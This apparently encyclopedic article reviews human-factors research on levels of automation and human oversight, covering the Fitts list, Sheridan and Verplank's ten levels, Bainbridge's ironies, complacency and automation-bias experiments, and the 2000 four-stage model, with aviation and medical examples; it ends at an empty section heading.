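# Levels of Automation and Human Oversight of Autonomous Systems

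## Dividing work between people and machines, 1951 to 1983

The level of automation of a function is how much of it a machine performs, on a scale from doing nothing to acting without telling anyone. Human oversight is what a person still does to supervise the machine's part, such as approving each action or watching and interrupting. Engineers and psychologists have studied the two together since the 1940s, first in aircraft, air traffic control and process plants, later in drones and robots, and recently in software agents. Their field is called human factors, or human engineering in its early years. A machine may be faster and steadier than a human operator and still need one when it fails. How well the operator copes with a failure depends a good deal on what the designer left the operator to do during normal operation.

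### The Fitts list

The best-known early attempt to divide work between people and machines by rule came from air traffic control. In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the country's future system, paid for a study by ten psychologists under Paul Fitts of Ohio State University. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) asked what people and machines each do better than the other. Later writers called their answer the Fitts list.

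The group concluded that people were better at detecting faint signals (the eye can see the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night), recognising patterns under changing conditions, improvising, making judgements that draw on long-stored experience, and reasoning inductively, which means forming new principles from masses of data. Machines were faster and more powerful, and were better at routine work, computation, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, and doing several things at once. Some of these conclusions were based on measurements. For example, pilots who had sat blindfolded until they lost their bearings took 1.55 seconds on average to begin levelling the aircraft after they saw their instruments again; an autopilot would have begun much sooner. The group described other statements as "little better than informed opinions" and added that nobody could foresee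 what machines might do in the future.

A designer can apply the list by breaking the job into functions and giving each whole function to whichever is better at it, the person or the machine. Kaliardos (1999), in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, reviewed this "comparison allocation" and two alternatives. "Leftover allocation" automates whatever engineers can automate and leaves the rest to people, while "economic allocation" maximises some measure of utility, such as profit. None had much success in practice, because designers can rarely define the best division for a whole system in advance, they have poor models of how operators think, and the best choice for each part may be a bad choice for the whole. Kaliardos notes that Fitts himself gave this last reason when he warned that comparison lists are often misleading.

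The 1951 study was less all-or-nothing than the list it is known for. Fitts and colleagues described four possible roles for the human: none in a fully automatic system, monitor of an automatic system, performer of certain critical functions in a semi-automatic one, and primary controller with help from better displays and computers. They particularly distrusted the monitor's role. Citing Norman Mackworth's experiments on sustained watching, they wrote that people grow bored and inattentive during long inactivity. They also argued that a controller cannot take over in an emergency without already understanding the current and recent traffic. They proposed instead that machines monitor people and block dangerous mistakes, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, noted in his foreword that readers might disagree on this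 point and that research should decide it.

### Supervisory control and the undersea robot

Cheap computers made it possible for a person and a machine to share a single function. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers first worked on displays and controls, then on engineering models of the whole human-machine loop, and finally on computers that help an operator make decisions or carry them out.

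Supervisory control belongs to that last phase. A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing, comparing with a target and acting, like the one a thermostat uses to keep a room warm. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define supervisory control as an arrangement in which a computer closes that loop through its own sensors and effectors, while one or more people set the starting conditions, watch, and adjust from time to time. They compare the computer to a knowledgeable staff member who stands between the operator and the process. Sheridan's undated essay *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience.

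The scale of ten levels came from work on one such system. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled vehicles with cameras, sonar and mechanical arms, which search the seabed, recover objects and do manual work at depths that are dangerous or impossible for divers. Much of this work differs each time, so a fixed program cannot do it. Steering by hand is also hard if the vehicle has no cable. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so signals are usually sent by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second and carries little data. At a distance of three kilometres, a command takes two seconds to arrive, and the operator waits at least two more to see the result in pictures that refresh slowly.

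In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank tried to help the operator by overlaying a prediction of the vehicle's movement on the slow video or sonar image. In simulation, this gave good control in conditions where control was otherwise practically impossible. The other remedy was to move the fast part of the control loop onto the vehicle, where there is no delay, so that the slow link carries only orders and reports.

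SUPERMAN, a system that T. L. Brooks was building in the same MIT laboratory, shows what such an order looks like. To have a mechanical arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator guides the arm to the nut and records the position with a button. The operator then enters a short program that tells the arm to grasp the nut, turn it half a revolution, pull back a little, and check the force on the arm. The program keeps looping back for another turn until the force is low, which means the nut is free. The computer runs the program by itself while the operator watches, ready to press a stop button or take control by pulling the control stick.

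According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank did not expect full autonomy to replace the undersea operator soon, because they saw neither the devices nor the understanding needed to build them. They also predicted that better computers would take over some human functions and make others more demanding. In the meantime, designers needed a way to describe the options between hand control and full autonomy.

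### The ten levels

The table gives the scale in the short form that most later work uses, with the person's side of each level filled in.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does | Place of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Chooses and acts | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among them and acts | In the loop |
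| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or not, and acts | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses | In the loop |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time unless the person vetoes | Can veto before the time runs out | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of the action afterwards | Out of the loop for this decision |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Can ask what happened | Out of the loop |
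| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | May or may not hear of it | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing | Out of the loop |

Suppose two airliners are flying at the same altitude on crossing tracks and will pass too close to each other in six minutes. At level 1, the air traffic controller notices the conflict on radar, thinks of ways to resolve it, picks one and radios the instruction to a pilot. At level 4, the computer suggests one solution, such as turning the northbound aircraft 20 degrees left. The controller can use, change or ignore the suggestion, and still has to radio any instruction to the pilot. At level 5, the computer makes the same suggestion but also displays a button, and it transmits the turn to the cockpit only if the controller presses it.

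At level 6 the computer announces the turn and transmits it after, say, 30 seconds unless the controller cancels. This reverses the effect of doing nothing. If the controller is busy with another aircraft, the conflict stays unresolved at level 5, but at level 6 the computer transmits a turn that nobody has checked. At level 7 the computer transmits the instruction at once and then tells the controller what it was. The controller can no longer prevent a poor turn, only correct it with another instruction. At level 10 the computer turns the aircraft and sends no message. The controller may see the track bend on the radar screen but has no part in the decision.

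The three loop terms that engineers, soldiers and lawyers use divide this scale more coarsely. A person is in the loop when each action needs their approval, on the loop when they watch and can interrupt, and out of the loop when they have no part in the individual decision. Levels 1 to 5 fit the first description and level 6 the second. Level 7 is borderline because a controller who reads every message and can correct the next instruction is out of the loop for each turn but arguably on the loop for the traffic as a whole. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety website, treats the long argument over keeping pilots and controllers "in the loop" as a choice of level rather than a yes-or-no question. It places the decision aids then reaching controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5.

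Sheridan and Verplank's original three-page table showed more than this list does. As Johnson and colleagues describe it, its three columns described the interaction, the human's functions and the computer's functions, with arrows showing which human and computer functions triggered or permitted each other. For example, the human might request options, the computer might get them and select an action, the human might approve it, and the computer might then start it and tell the human the result. The table's title limited the scheme to "a single elemental decisive step", meaning one decision rather than a whole job.

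The short version keeps only the description of what the computer does. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens printed it in 2000 alongside a model that gives each of four stages of a task its own level. Critics have since objected to how much the shortening lost. At level 6, the computer in the 1978 text informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the short list allows the human a restricted time to veto, which is a different job for a controller with several other aircraft to watch.

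### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Designers move up the scale partly to relieve the operator. Workload, the demand that a task makes on an operator's limited mental capacity, is the usual measure of that relief. The most common way to measure it is to ask. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, operators rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly they think they performed. They then go through all 15 pairs of scales and pick from each pair the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight $w_i$, and with ratings $r_i$ the overall score is

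$$W = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

An operator who rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, scores about 65. Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average.

Ratings depend on what people notice and remember about their own effort. A secondary task measures spare capacity from behaviour instead. The operator does the main job as well as possible and uses any remaining attention to respond to a tone or a light. Slower or missed responses indicate less spare capacity. However, the extra task can disturb the main one, and a listening task may miss an overload that is mostly visual.

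Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, developed in the late 1980s and 1990s, has three parts: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. In her test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher freezes a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict and blanks the screens. The operator then answers questions such as where each aircraft is, which two are in conflict, and which will soon leave the sector. The researcher scores the answers against the simulator's record. SAGAT works only in simulation because nobody can freeze live traffic. It also tests memory, so an operator who does not remember a figure but knows exactly where to find it will score badly.

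Automation can reduce a controller's awareness along with their workload. When a computer resolves conflicts at level 7, the controller doesn't have to work them out and so has less reason to look closely at the traffic.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described what happens to operators under heavy automation, drawing mainly on process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to remove him runs into two ironies. First, designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of operating trouble. Second, the designer still practises leftover allocation, leaving the operator whatever tasks the designer "cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job.

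The operator's remaining work is mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skills that watching does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. Without practice, operators lose fine timing first, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice, just when something is wrong with the plant and the job requires more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people easily retrieve only what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire those skills.

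The operator also lacks a current picture of the process, or what is now called situation awareness. Manual operators, she noted, may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator called in by an alarm has not had this preparation, and must either act on minimal information or take time to find out what is happening.

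She argued that operators also have trouble monitoring automation. She cited the same line of Mackworth's research as the 1951 group, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the company installed it to decide faster and on more information than he can. He can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

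Bainbridge's paper draws on other people's studies, which support some of its claims better than others. The evidence on vigilance and on practised and unpractised operators was solid, but the concern about the next generation of operators was a forecast. Bainbridge reported mixed results on whether computer aids relieve people. In one study, the aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. In another, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had more to do. Computer aids seemed to help when the workload was high.

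Her remedies follow from the diagnosis. A plant that is simple and cheap to shut down should do so automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic because no human can react in time. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Automatic systems should fail obviously, since a good controller can mask a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by a method and at a pace that the person can follow, even if a faster method exists.

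Operators should also control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or else practise on a simulator. Written procedures cannot replace this practice, because they never cover every case. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies that point to the profession itself, which tends to treat variation in human performance as a defect to remove, although its own procedures and automation would seldom work without that variation. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of case studies from three domains, concludes that technology has become faster and more reliable but the ironies remain. The last irony on Bainbridge's list is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest spending on training.

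## Monitoring failures and loss of awareness: experiments of the 1990s

Bainbridge had argued that people are poor at monitoring automatic systems and at taking over from them. During the 1990s psychologists began to measure both. They built simulations in which the automation failed at moments the experimenters chose, then recorded how many failures people caught and how long they took to recover.

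### Complacency

Accident investigators had blamed complacency for years before anyone tested for it. NASA's reporting system for aviation incidents had a complacency category for pilots who grew self-satisfied and assumed without good reason that all was well. But analysts applied this label already knowing that something had gone wrong, so it could not show whether the crew had checked less than they should have. In the experimental literature, complacency means checking automation too little when it has usually been right.

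In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults do three tasks at once on a computer. The participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four gauges for pointers that moved off centre. The gauge task was mostly automated. When the computer detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. There were twelve ten-minute blocks, each with sixteen malfunctions. The researchers warned all participants that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch the malfunctions it missed.

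One group used automation with constant reliability. For half of these people the computer caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each block (87.5%), and for the other half it caught 9 (56.25%). In the other group, reliability alternated between those two values every ten minutes. Averaged over people and blocks, the automation missed 4.5 malfunctions per block in both groups. The psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view if the device goes on behaving the same way. Based on her argument, the prediction was that variable reliability would keep people from forming a fixed view of the automation.

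The variable group soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the computer missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. The difference was significant in every block after the first. In the last two blocks, the researchers switched the automation off without warning, so participants had to detect all sixteen faults themselves. The constant group improved but still detected fewer faults than the variable group.

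The evidence points to attention as the cause. Both groups had detected faults equally well when they did the whole job by hand, so the constant group did not lack ability. They did not respond any faster, so they weren't trading accuracy for speed. The clearest evidence came from a second experiment reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), which brought the total to 40 people. When watching the gauges was the only job, people caught the failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or variable. The constant group in the first experiment missed failures because they had other work and steady automation gave them a reason to attend to it, not because of the boredom that Mackworth had studied.

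### Whether low checking is a mistake

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures do not prove complacency. Anyone with several displays to watch has to leave each of them unwatched some of the time, and even an ideal schedule of looking will miss some brief events. On this view a look at the automation is worthwhile only if

$$p\,L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the look reveals a fault the automation has missed, $L$ is the loss that catching the fault prevents, and $c$ is the cost of turning away from other work.

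In the 1992 experiment $p$ was small. At 87.5% reliability, a 600-second block contained two missed faults lasting at most ten seconds each, so a glance at a random moment had about a 1 in 30 chance of finding one. To be sure of catching both, a person had to look every ten seconds, or about sixty times per block. Looking less often was not obviously careless, and the case for looking elsewhere is stronger in a real cockpit because failures are far rarer there.

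The data only partly support this defence. If people had matched their checking to the failure rate, those who faced seven faults missed by the automation per block should have caught a larger share than those who faced two. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between them, which they called somewhat surprising, but the subgroups were small. Checking also did not seem to interfere much with other tasks, since the variable group caught far more faults and did just as well at tracking and fuel management. However, the researchers inferred attention from detections and did not record where people looked. To show that someone checks too little, an experimenter needs both a record of the checks and a standard for how many there should have been.

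### Automation bias

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people use a machine's advice. They used the term "automation bias" for relying on the machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. This bias leads to omission errors, in which a person misses an event because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice from the machine.

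Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator. Half had only their instruments, and the other half also had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the researchers told both groups that the instruments were 100% reliable. The students with the computer could therefore have caught any of its mistakes by checking their instruments, but they did worse than the students without it. They missed events that the computer had not flagged and followed recommendations that their instruments contradicted.

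Students in a simple simulator may not behave like professionals, so Mosier, Skitka, Heers and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots through simulated flights in a "glass cockpit", where computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots made both kinds of error too. The researchers tried to make some of them feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable causes pilots to check, because careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

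The same pilots often remembered cues that had never appeared. When asked how they had reached a decision, they described the evidence that would normally have accompanied the event. Investigators who rely on a crew's own account of an incident may therefore wrongly believe that the crew confirmed the computer's warning.

Complacency and automation bias overlap in omission errors. If a pilot misses a fault that the computer did not flag, an observer cannot easily tell whether the pilot had stopped checking or had taken the lack of an alert as evidence that nothing was wrong. The two are easier to distinguish in commission errors, because a pilot can look at the right instrument, see that it contradicts the computer, and follow the computer anyway, which training to look more often would not prevent.

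### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) widened the subject from monitoring to the whole relationship between people and automation, including the people who design and buy it. It classified that relationship as use, misuse, disuse, or abuse.

*Use* is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off, as when a pilot engages the autopilot for a long cruise and disengages it to land by hand. Trust, workload and perceived risk all affect this decision. Parasuraman and Riley thought it was hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ so much.

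*Misuse* is relying on automation too much. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes an accident that fits this definition. In 1987, the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 began their take-off from Detroit without setting the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. They had relied on an automatic system to warn them and had not checked for themselves. The system gave no warning, the aircraft crashed, and only one person on board survived.

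*Disuse* is neglecting automation that could help, and false alarms are its usual cause. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who choose an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose that a detector catches 99% of real faults ($h$), raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong ($f$), and that one check in a thousand involves a real fault ($b$). The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

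$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)} = \frac{0.00099}{0.00099 + 0.00999} \approx 0.09$$

About ten in every eleven alarms are false, even though the detector's specifications look excellent. Operators who work with such an alarm learn to ignore it or find a way to turn it off. It is hard to blame them, since an operator who doubts any particular alarm will usually be right.

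*Abuse* occurs when designers build automation, or managers impose it, without due regard for its effect on the people who work with it. The operator may not be at fault. One night in January 1996, a Washington subway train failed to stop at Shady Grove, the last station on its line, ran about 470 feet past the platform into a rail yard, and struck an empty train. The moving train's operator was killed (National Transportation Safety Board, 1996, *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train*). Parasuraman and Riley attribute the accident partly to a management policy that denied operators manual control in bad weather. They add that abuse encourages misuse and disuse, because it leaves the operator with whatever role the automation does not fill. Bainbridge had criticized engineers for leaving operators the leftover tasks, and this argument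 extends her criticism to managers.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

A person may notice a failure at once and still handle it badly. The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when someone who has been monitoring automation, rather than controlling the system, takes over more slowly or less effectively. Possible causes include lost skill, poor vigilance, and missing feedback, such as when a pilot no longer feels the aircraft respond through the controls.

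Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tried to find out which cause mattered most. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reaches decisions by applying rules, and varied how much control operators kept. When the expert system failed, operators had to decide unaided, and those with poor situation awareness took longer. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control operators had kept while the system was working.

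Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A navigator choosing between two routes must work out what is wrong with each, while one who only approves the computer's route can stop as soon as nothing looks wrong, and so may understand less of the same map. If this is right, a better display alone will not solve the problem. Lost skill is a less plausible cause here, since skills fade over months, not within a laboratory session. However, the link between awareness and decision time is only a correlation, and taking people out of the task could have changed both.

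Operators can also lose track of what the automation is doing. In slides for a talk in 2000, Endsley listed the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, whose crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees.

### Endsley and Kaber's ten levels

If keeping some control protects an operator's awareness, a designer needs to know which part of the task the operator should keep. The Sheridan and Verplank scale offers little help because it mostly describes who makes a decision and who is told about it. Mica Endsley and David Kaber built another ten-level scale by dividing a task into four functions (monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it) and assigning each to the person, the computer or both.

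| Level | Name | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2 | Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3 | Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4 | Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5 | Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6 | Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
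| 7 | Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8 | Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9 | Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10 | Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The order of the levels is partly a matter of judgement. From level 7 to level 8, for instance, the computer takes over selection but gives back some of the work of generating options, so level 8 is not obviously more automated.

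Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested all ten levels of automation on 30 university students. Kaber and Endsley give the details of the experiment. Coloured boxes of different sizes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. The students earned points by eliminating boxes and lost points when one reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, leaving the student in manual control for a minute each time. In the other two the researchers gave three SAGAT tests.

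When the automation was working, people dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made the plan and the computer helped to carry it out. Performance was poorer when person and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone, perhaps because reading and comparing the computer's proposals took time that people needed for the boxes. However, the most boxes slipped through under manual control, and the fewest at levels 7 and 8.

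After a failure, the students who had been working at levels 3 and 8 did worst, taking longer to regain control and then handling fewer boxes by hand. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the queuing of boxes in advance at both levels, which kept attention on future boxes while the present ones went wrong. Batch processing was among the best levels in normal running but among the worst after a failure. Action support, which differs from it only in that the person still helps carry out the plan, did well in both conditions.

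The results for situation awareness agreed less well with the 1995 study. People understood the state of the task better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer made or shared the selection, than under manual control. Workload was also lower when the computer did the selecting, and the researchers thought this left people more time to take in the screen. But at level 8 people understood the task well and still recovered poorly, so good awareness as measured by SAGAT did not guarantee a good takeover. There were also few failure trials, only about six for each level if they were spread evenly.

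Kaber and Endsley nonetheless took the results as support for intermediate levels, which would keep the person involved and still give the computer the work it does well. They expected the benefits to carry over to nuclear plants, refineries and smelters. By 1999 this position appealed to the field because it offered a way to avoid Bainbridge's ironies without giving up automation. It was years before anyone tested it on pooled results from many experiments, and Kaber and Endsley's own data gave it mixed support. Batch processing and action support, neighbouring levels below the middle of the scale, differ in whether the person still helps carry out the plan, and they led to very different recoveries.

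## The 2000 model: four stages, each with its own level

Endsley and Kaber had divided a task into four functions, but their scale allowed only ten combinations of them. It had no level for a designer who wanted a computer to do all the monitoring and a person to make every decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens removed this restriction in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). Their model, one of the most cited in the field, divides a task into four stages and lets the designer set the level of automation separately for each.

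### Why one scale was not enough

The model grew out of a study of air traffic control. At the request of a congressional subcommittee and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US National Research Council set up a panel in late 1994 to examine plans for automating controllers' work. Wickens led the panel, Parasuraman helped to edit its reports, and Sheridan was a member. They began with the ten levels but found they needed more than one scale. Wickens explained this at a 1998 conference whose papers are collected in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998).

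The ten levels describe how a person and a computer share a decision, but some of the most promising tools for controllers did not make or suggest decisions. In the case of the two airliners on crossing tracks, a program that projects both tracks forward and marks where they will meet spares the controller some of the hardest thinking. Because it offers no options, it is at level 1 on the scale, the same as a bare radar screen. The scale also treats very different aids as equal. Two programs that each suggest one turn are both at level 4, even if one displays all the traffic and the other hides every aircraft it rates as irrelevant, leaving the controller much less information for checking the suggestion.

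The panel therefore used three scales: one for integrating information, one for choosing an action and one for executing it. Parasuraman and his co-authors then split the first scale in two, because a machine can collect data without drawing conclusions from it.

### The four stages

The stages follow a simple account of how people process information: they sense it, interpret it in working memory, decide, and respond. Real thinking is less orderly, since people often perceive and act at the same time. Parasuraman, Sheridan, and Wickens accepted this simplification because they wanted a scheme designers could use rather than a theory of the mind.

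| Stage | Example at a lower level | Example at a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Radar sweeps the sky and the screen shows every aircraft | The screen shows only the aircraft most likely to be a threat |
| Information analysis | The computer projects the track of one aircraft | The computer combines tracks, speeds and altitudes into one conflict warning |
| Decision and action selection | The computer lists several possible turns | The computer picks the turn |
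| Action implementation | The computer drafts a message for the controller to send | The computer transmits the message |

Within information acquisition, the important distinction is between highlighting, which leaves the other data in view, and filtering, which removes them. If the computer picks out the wrong aircraft, a controller can still find the right one on a highlighted display but not on a filtered one.

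Analysis and decision are easy to confuse because both produce a message on a screen. A prediction that two aircraft will pass within three miles of each other will turn out true or false. Advice to turn the northbound aircraft also depends on somebody's judgement, built into the program, of how much a delay matters compared with the risk of a collision. The ten levels apply to the decision stage. For the other three stages, the model has only a continuum from low to high.

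Automating action implementation replaces the operator's hand or voice. A photocopier that sorts and staples pages automates this stage at a higher level than one that leaves them loose, though the user decides what to copy in both cases.

The levels at the four stages make up a system's profile. An airliner's ground-proximity warning system automatically measures height and predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It then issues a "pull up" warning, which is level 4 for the decision, and leaves the flying to the pilot. The automatic collision-avoidance system on some fighter aircraft measures and predicts in the same way, but if the pilot does not react, it takes the controls and flies the recovery. The two systems have similar levels at the first two stages and very different levels at the last two. Ten levels at every stage would allow 10,000 profiles, although many would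 be useless, since a computer cannot choose a heading without data about the aircraft.

### The design procedure

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge a profile first by its effect on the operator, because automation changes the work that remains for people and may add new work, such as coordinating with the machine. In their procedure, designers choose which stages to automate, set a provisional level for each, and then check the profile against two sets of criteria. If it fails, they go back and revise it.

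Suppose a company is designing a system that keeps up a patient's blood pressure during surgery by adjusting the flow of a drug. The designers first establish that they could automate all four stages, since a sensor can measure the pressure, a program can predict where it is heading and choose a dose, and a pump can deliver the drug. They then choose a provisional level for each stage. They might pick high levels for measuring, predicting and pumping, and level 7 for choosing the dose, so that the computer changes the dose and then informs the anaesthetist.

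The primary criteria concern the anaesthetist:

- **Workload.** The system should reduce it, and probably will, unless it demands a lot of typing and confirming at the busiest moments of the operation.
- **Situation awareness.** An anaesthetist who no longer chooses the doses may not notice that the patient needs more and more of the drug, which can be a sign of bleeding.
- **Complacency.** After a hundred uneventful operations the anaesthetist may stop comparing the doses with the pressure readings.
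- **Skill loss.** Experienced staff will get out of practice at adjusting the drug by hand, and trainees may never learn.

At level 7 the design does well on workload but badly on the other three. The designers might therefore try level 5, where the computer proposes each change and the anaesthetist approves it, and ask the same four questions again.

Once a profile meets the primary criteria, the designers apply the secondary criteria, chiefly the reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong decisions and actions. A surgeon leaning on the patient's arm may produce a false reading, and a large dose given in response could cause a stroke. These risks are reasons to keep the approval step and to display the raw pressure trace beside the computer's prediction. But if the pressure can collapse faster than a busy anaesthetist can approve doses, waiting for approval is also dangerous,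 and the designers might allow small changes without it. They would then have to check the altered profile against the primary criteria again.

The loop is necessary because the two sets of criteria depend on each other. Complacency does no harm if the automation never fails, so nobody can judge how much it matters without knowing how reliable the automation is. Making the automation more reliable does not entirely remove the problem because, as Bainbridge had argued, the operators of a system that rarely fails get the least practice at dealing with failure.

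### The air traffic control example

The paper's main worked example was the air traffic control system that the panel had studied. Wickens described the existing North American system as extremely safe. It handled about 60 million take-offs and landings a year, and in 40 years no mid-air collision death had been directly associated with it. New automation was meant to let the system handle more traffic, but could easily have made it less safe. The panel set a conditional upper limit for each kind of automation.

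| Stage | Highest level recommended | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition and analysis | High | The automation must be reliable |
| Decision | Intermediate for risky decisions, high for others | The level depends on what a wrong decision would cost |
| Implementation | High | The level of decision automation must not also be high |

Air traffic controllers must keep track of a lot mentally, including where each aircraft will be in several minutes. Automating information acquisition and analysis takes over part of that memory work and can improve their awareness of the traffic and reduce their workload. Two tools then under development, the User Request Evaluation Tool and the Center TRACON Automation System, predicted future aircraft positions and left the decisions to the controller.

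The condition about reliability came from experiments with help that was wrong or incomplete. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull gave people an aid that marked military targets on a display. Participants found the marked targets more easily, but they were more likely to miss unmarked ones that were more dangerous and in plain view. Conejo and Wickens had pilots look for a known target and sometimes marked the wrong object. The pilots often chose the marked object, sometimes even when the right one was visible. Wickens concluded that designers needed displays that show how far to trust a cue. One candidate was the likelihood alarm, which has a middle setting for "possible danger" as well as on and off.

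For decisions, the panel distinguished between low and high risk. A computer can safely decide when to hand an aircraft over to the controller of the next sector, because a mistake there does little harm. But a mistake in choosing a manoeuvre in heavy traffic could be fatal, and a controller who is out of the loop may not catch it. For high-risk decisions, the panel therefore stopped at intermediate levels, at which the computer may recommend a manoeuvre but the controller still decides.

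Once the controller has chosen an action, there is little reason to make them type or speak the instruction too, so a high level of automation is acceptable at the implementation stage unless the system also makes the decision. A person can notice that an action is wrong while choosing it or while carrying it out by hand, and a system with high levels of automation at both stages removes both chances.

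Wickens also argued that controllers would have less time to respond if the automation failed, because its purpose was to fit more aircraft into the same airspace by flying them closer together. Yet lower awareness and rusty skills would mean that controllers needed more time. There was little evidence on how much more. In one study, trained private pilots sometimes took 30 to 40 seconds to notice and diagnose a serious failure in an automated aircraft. Two airliners flying towards each other at 450 knots each cover nearly nine nautical miles between them in 35 seconds, and controllers normally keep aircraft at cruising height at least five miles apart. The panel asked for much more data on how teams react to emergencies they have never met before, and particularly on the slowest reactions, since a slow response can endanger passengers even if the average response is fast.

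These recommendations are limits for one industry, and the model does not generate them automatically. Parasuraman and colleagues offered it as a guide to choosing stages and levels. It has no common unit for workload, awareness and skill, so designers cannot use it to calculate how much lost awareness a lighter workload is worth. Two competent teams could apply the same criteria to the same system and end up with different profiles. But the procedure requires both teams to consider the operator at each stage, which leftover allocation never did.

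### Comparing the expected costs of human and machine

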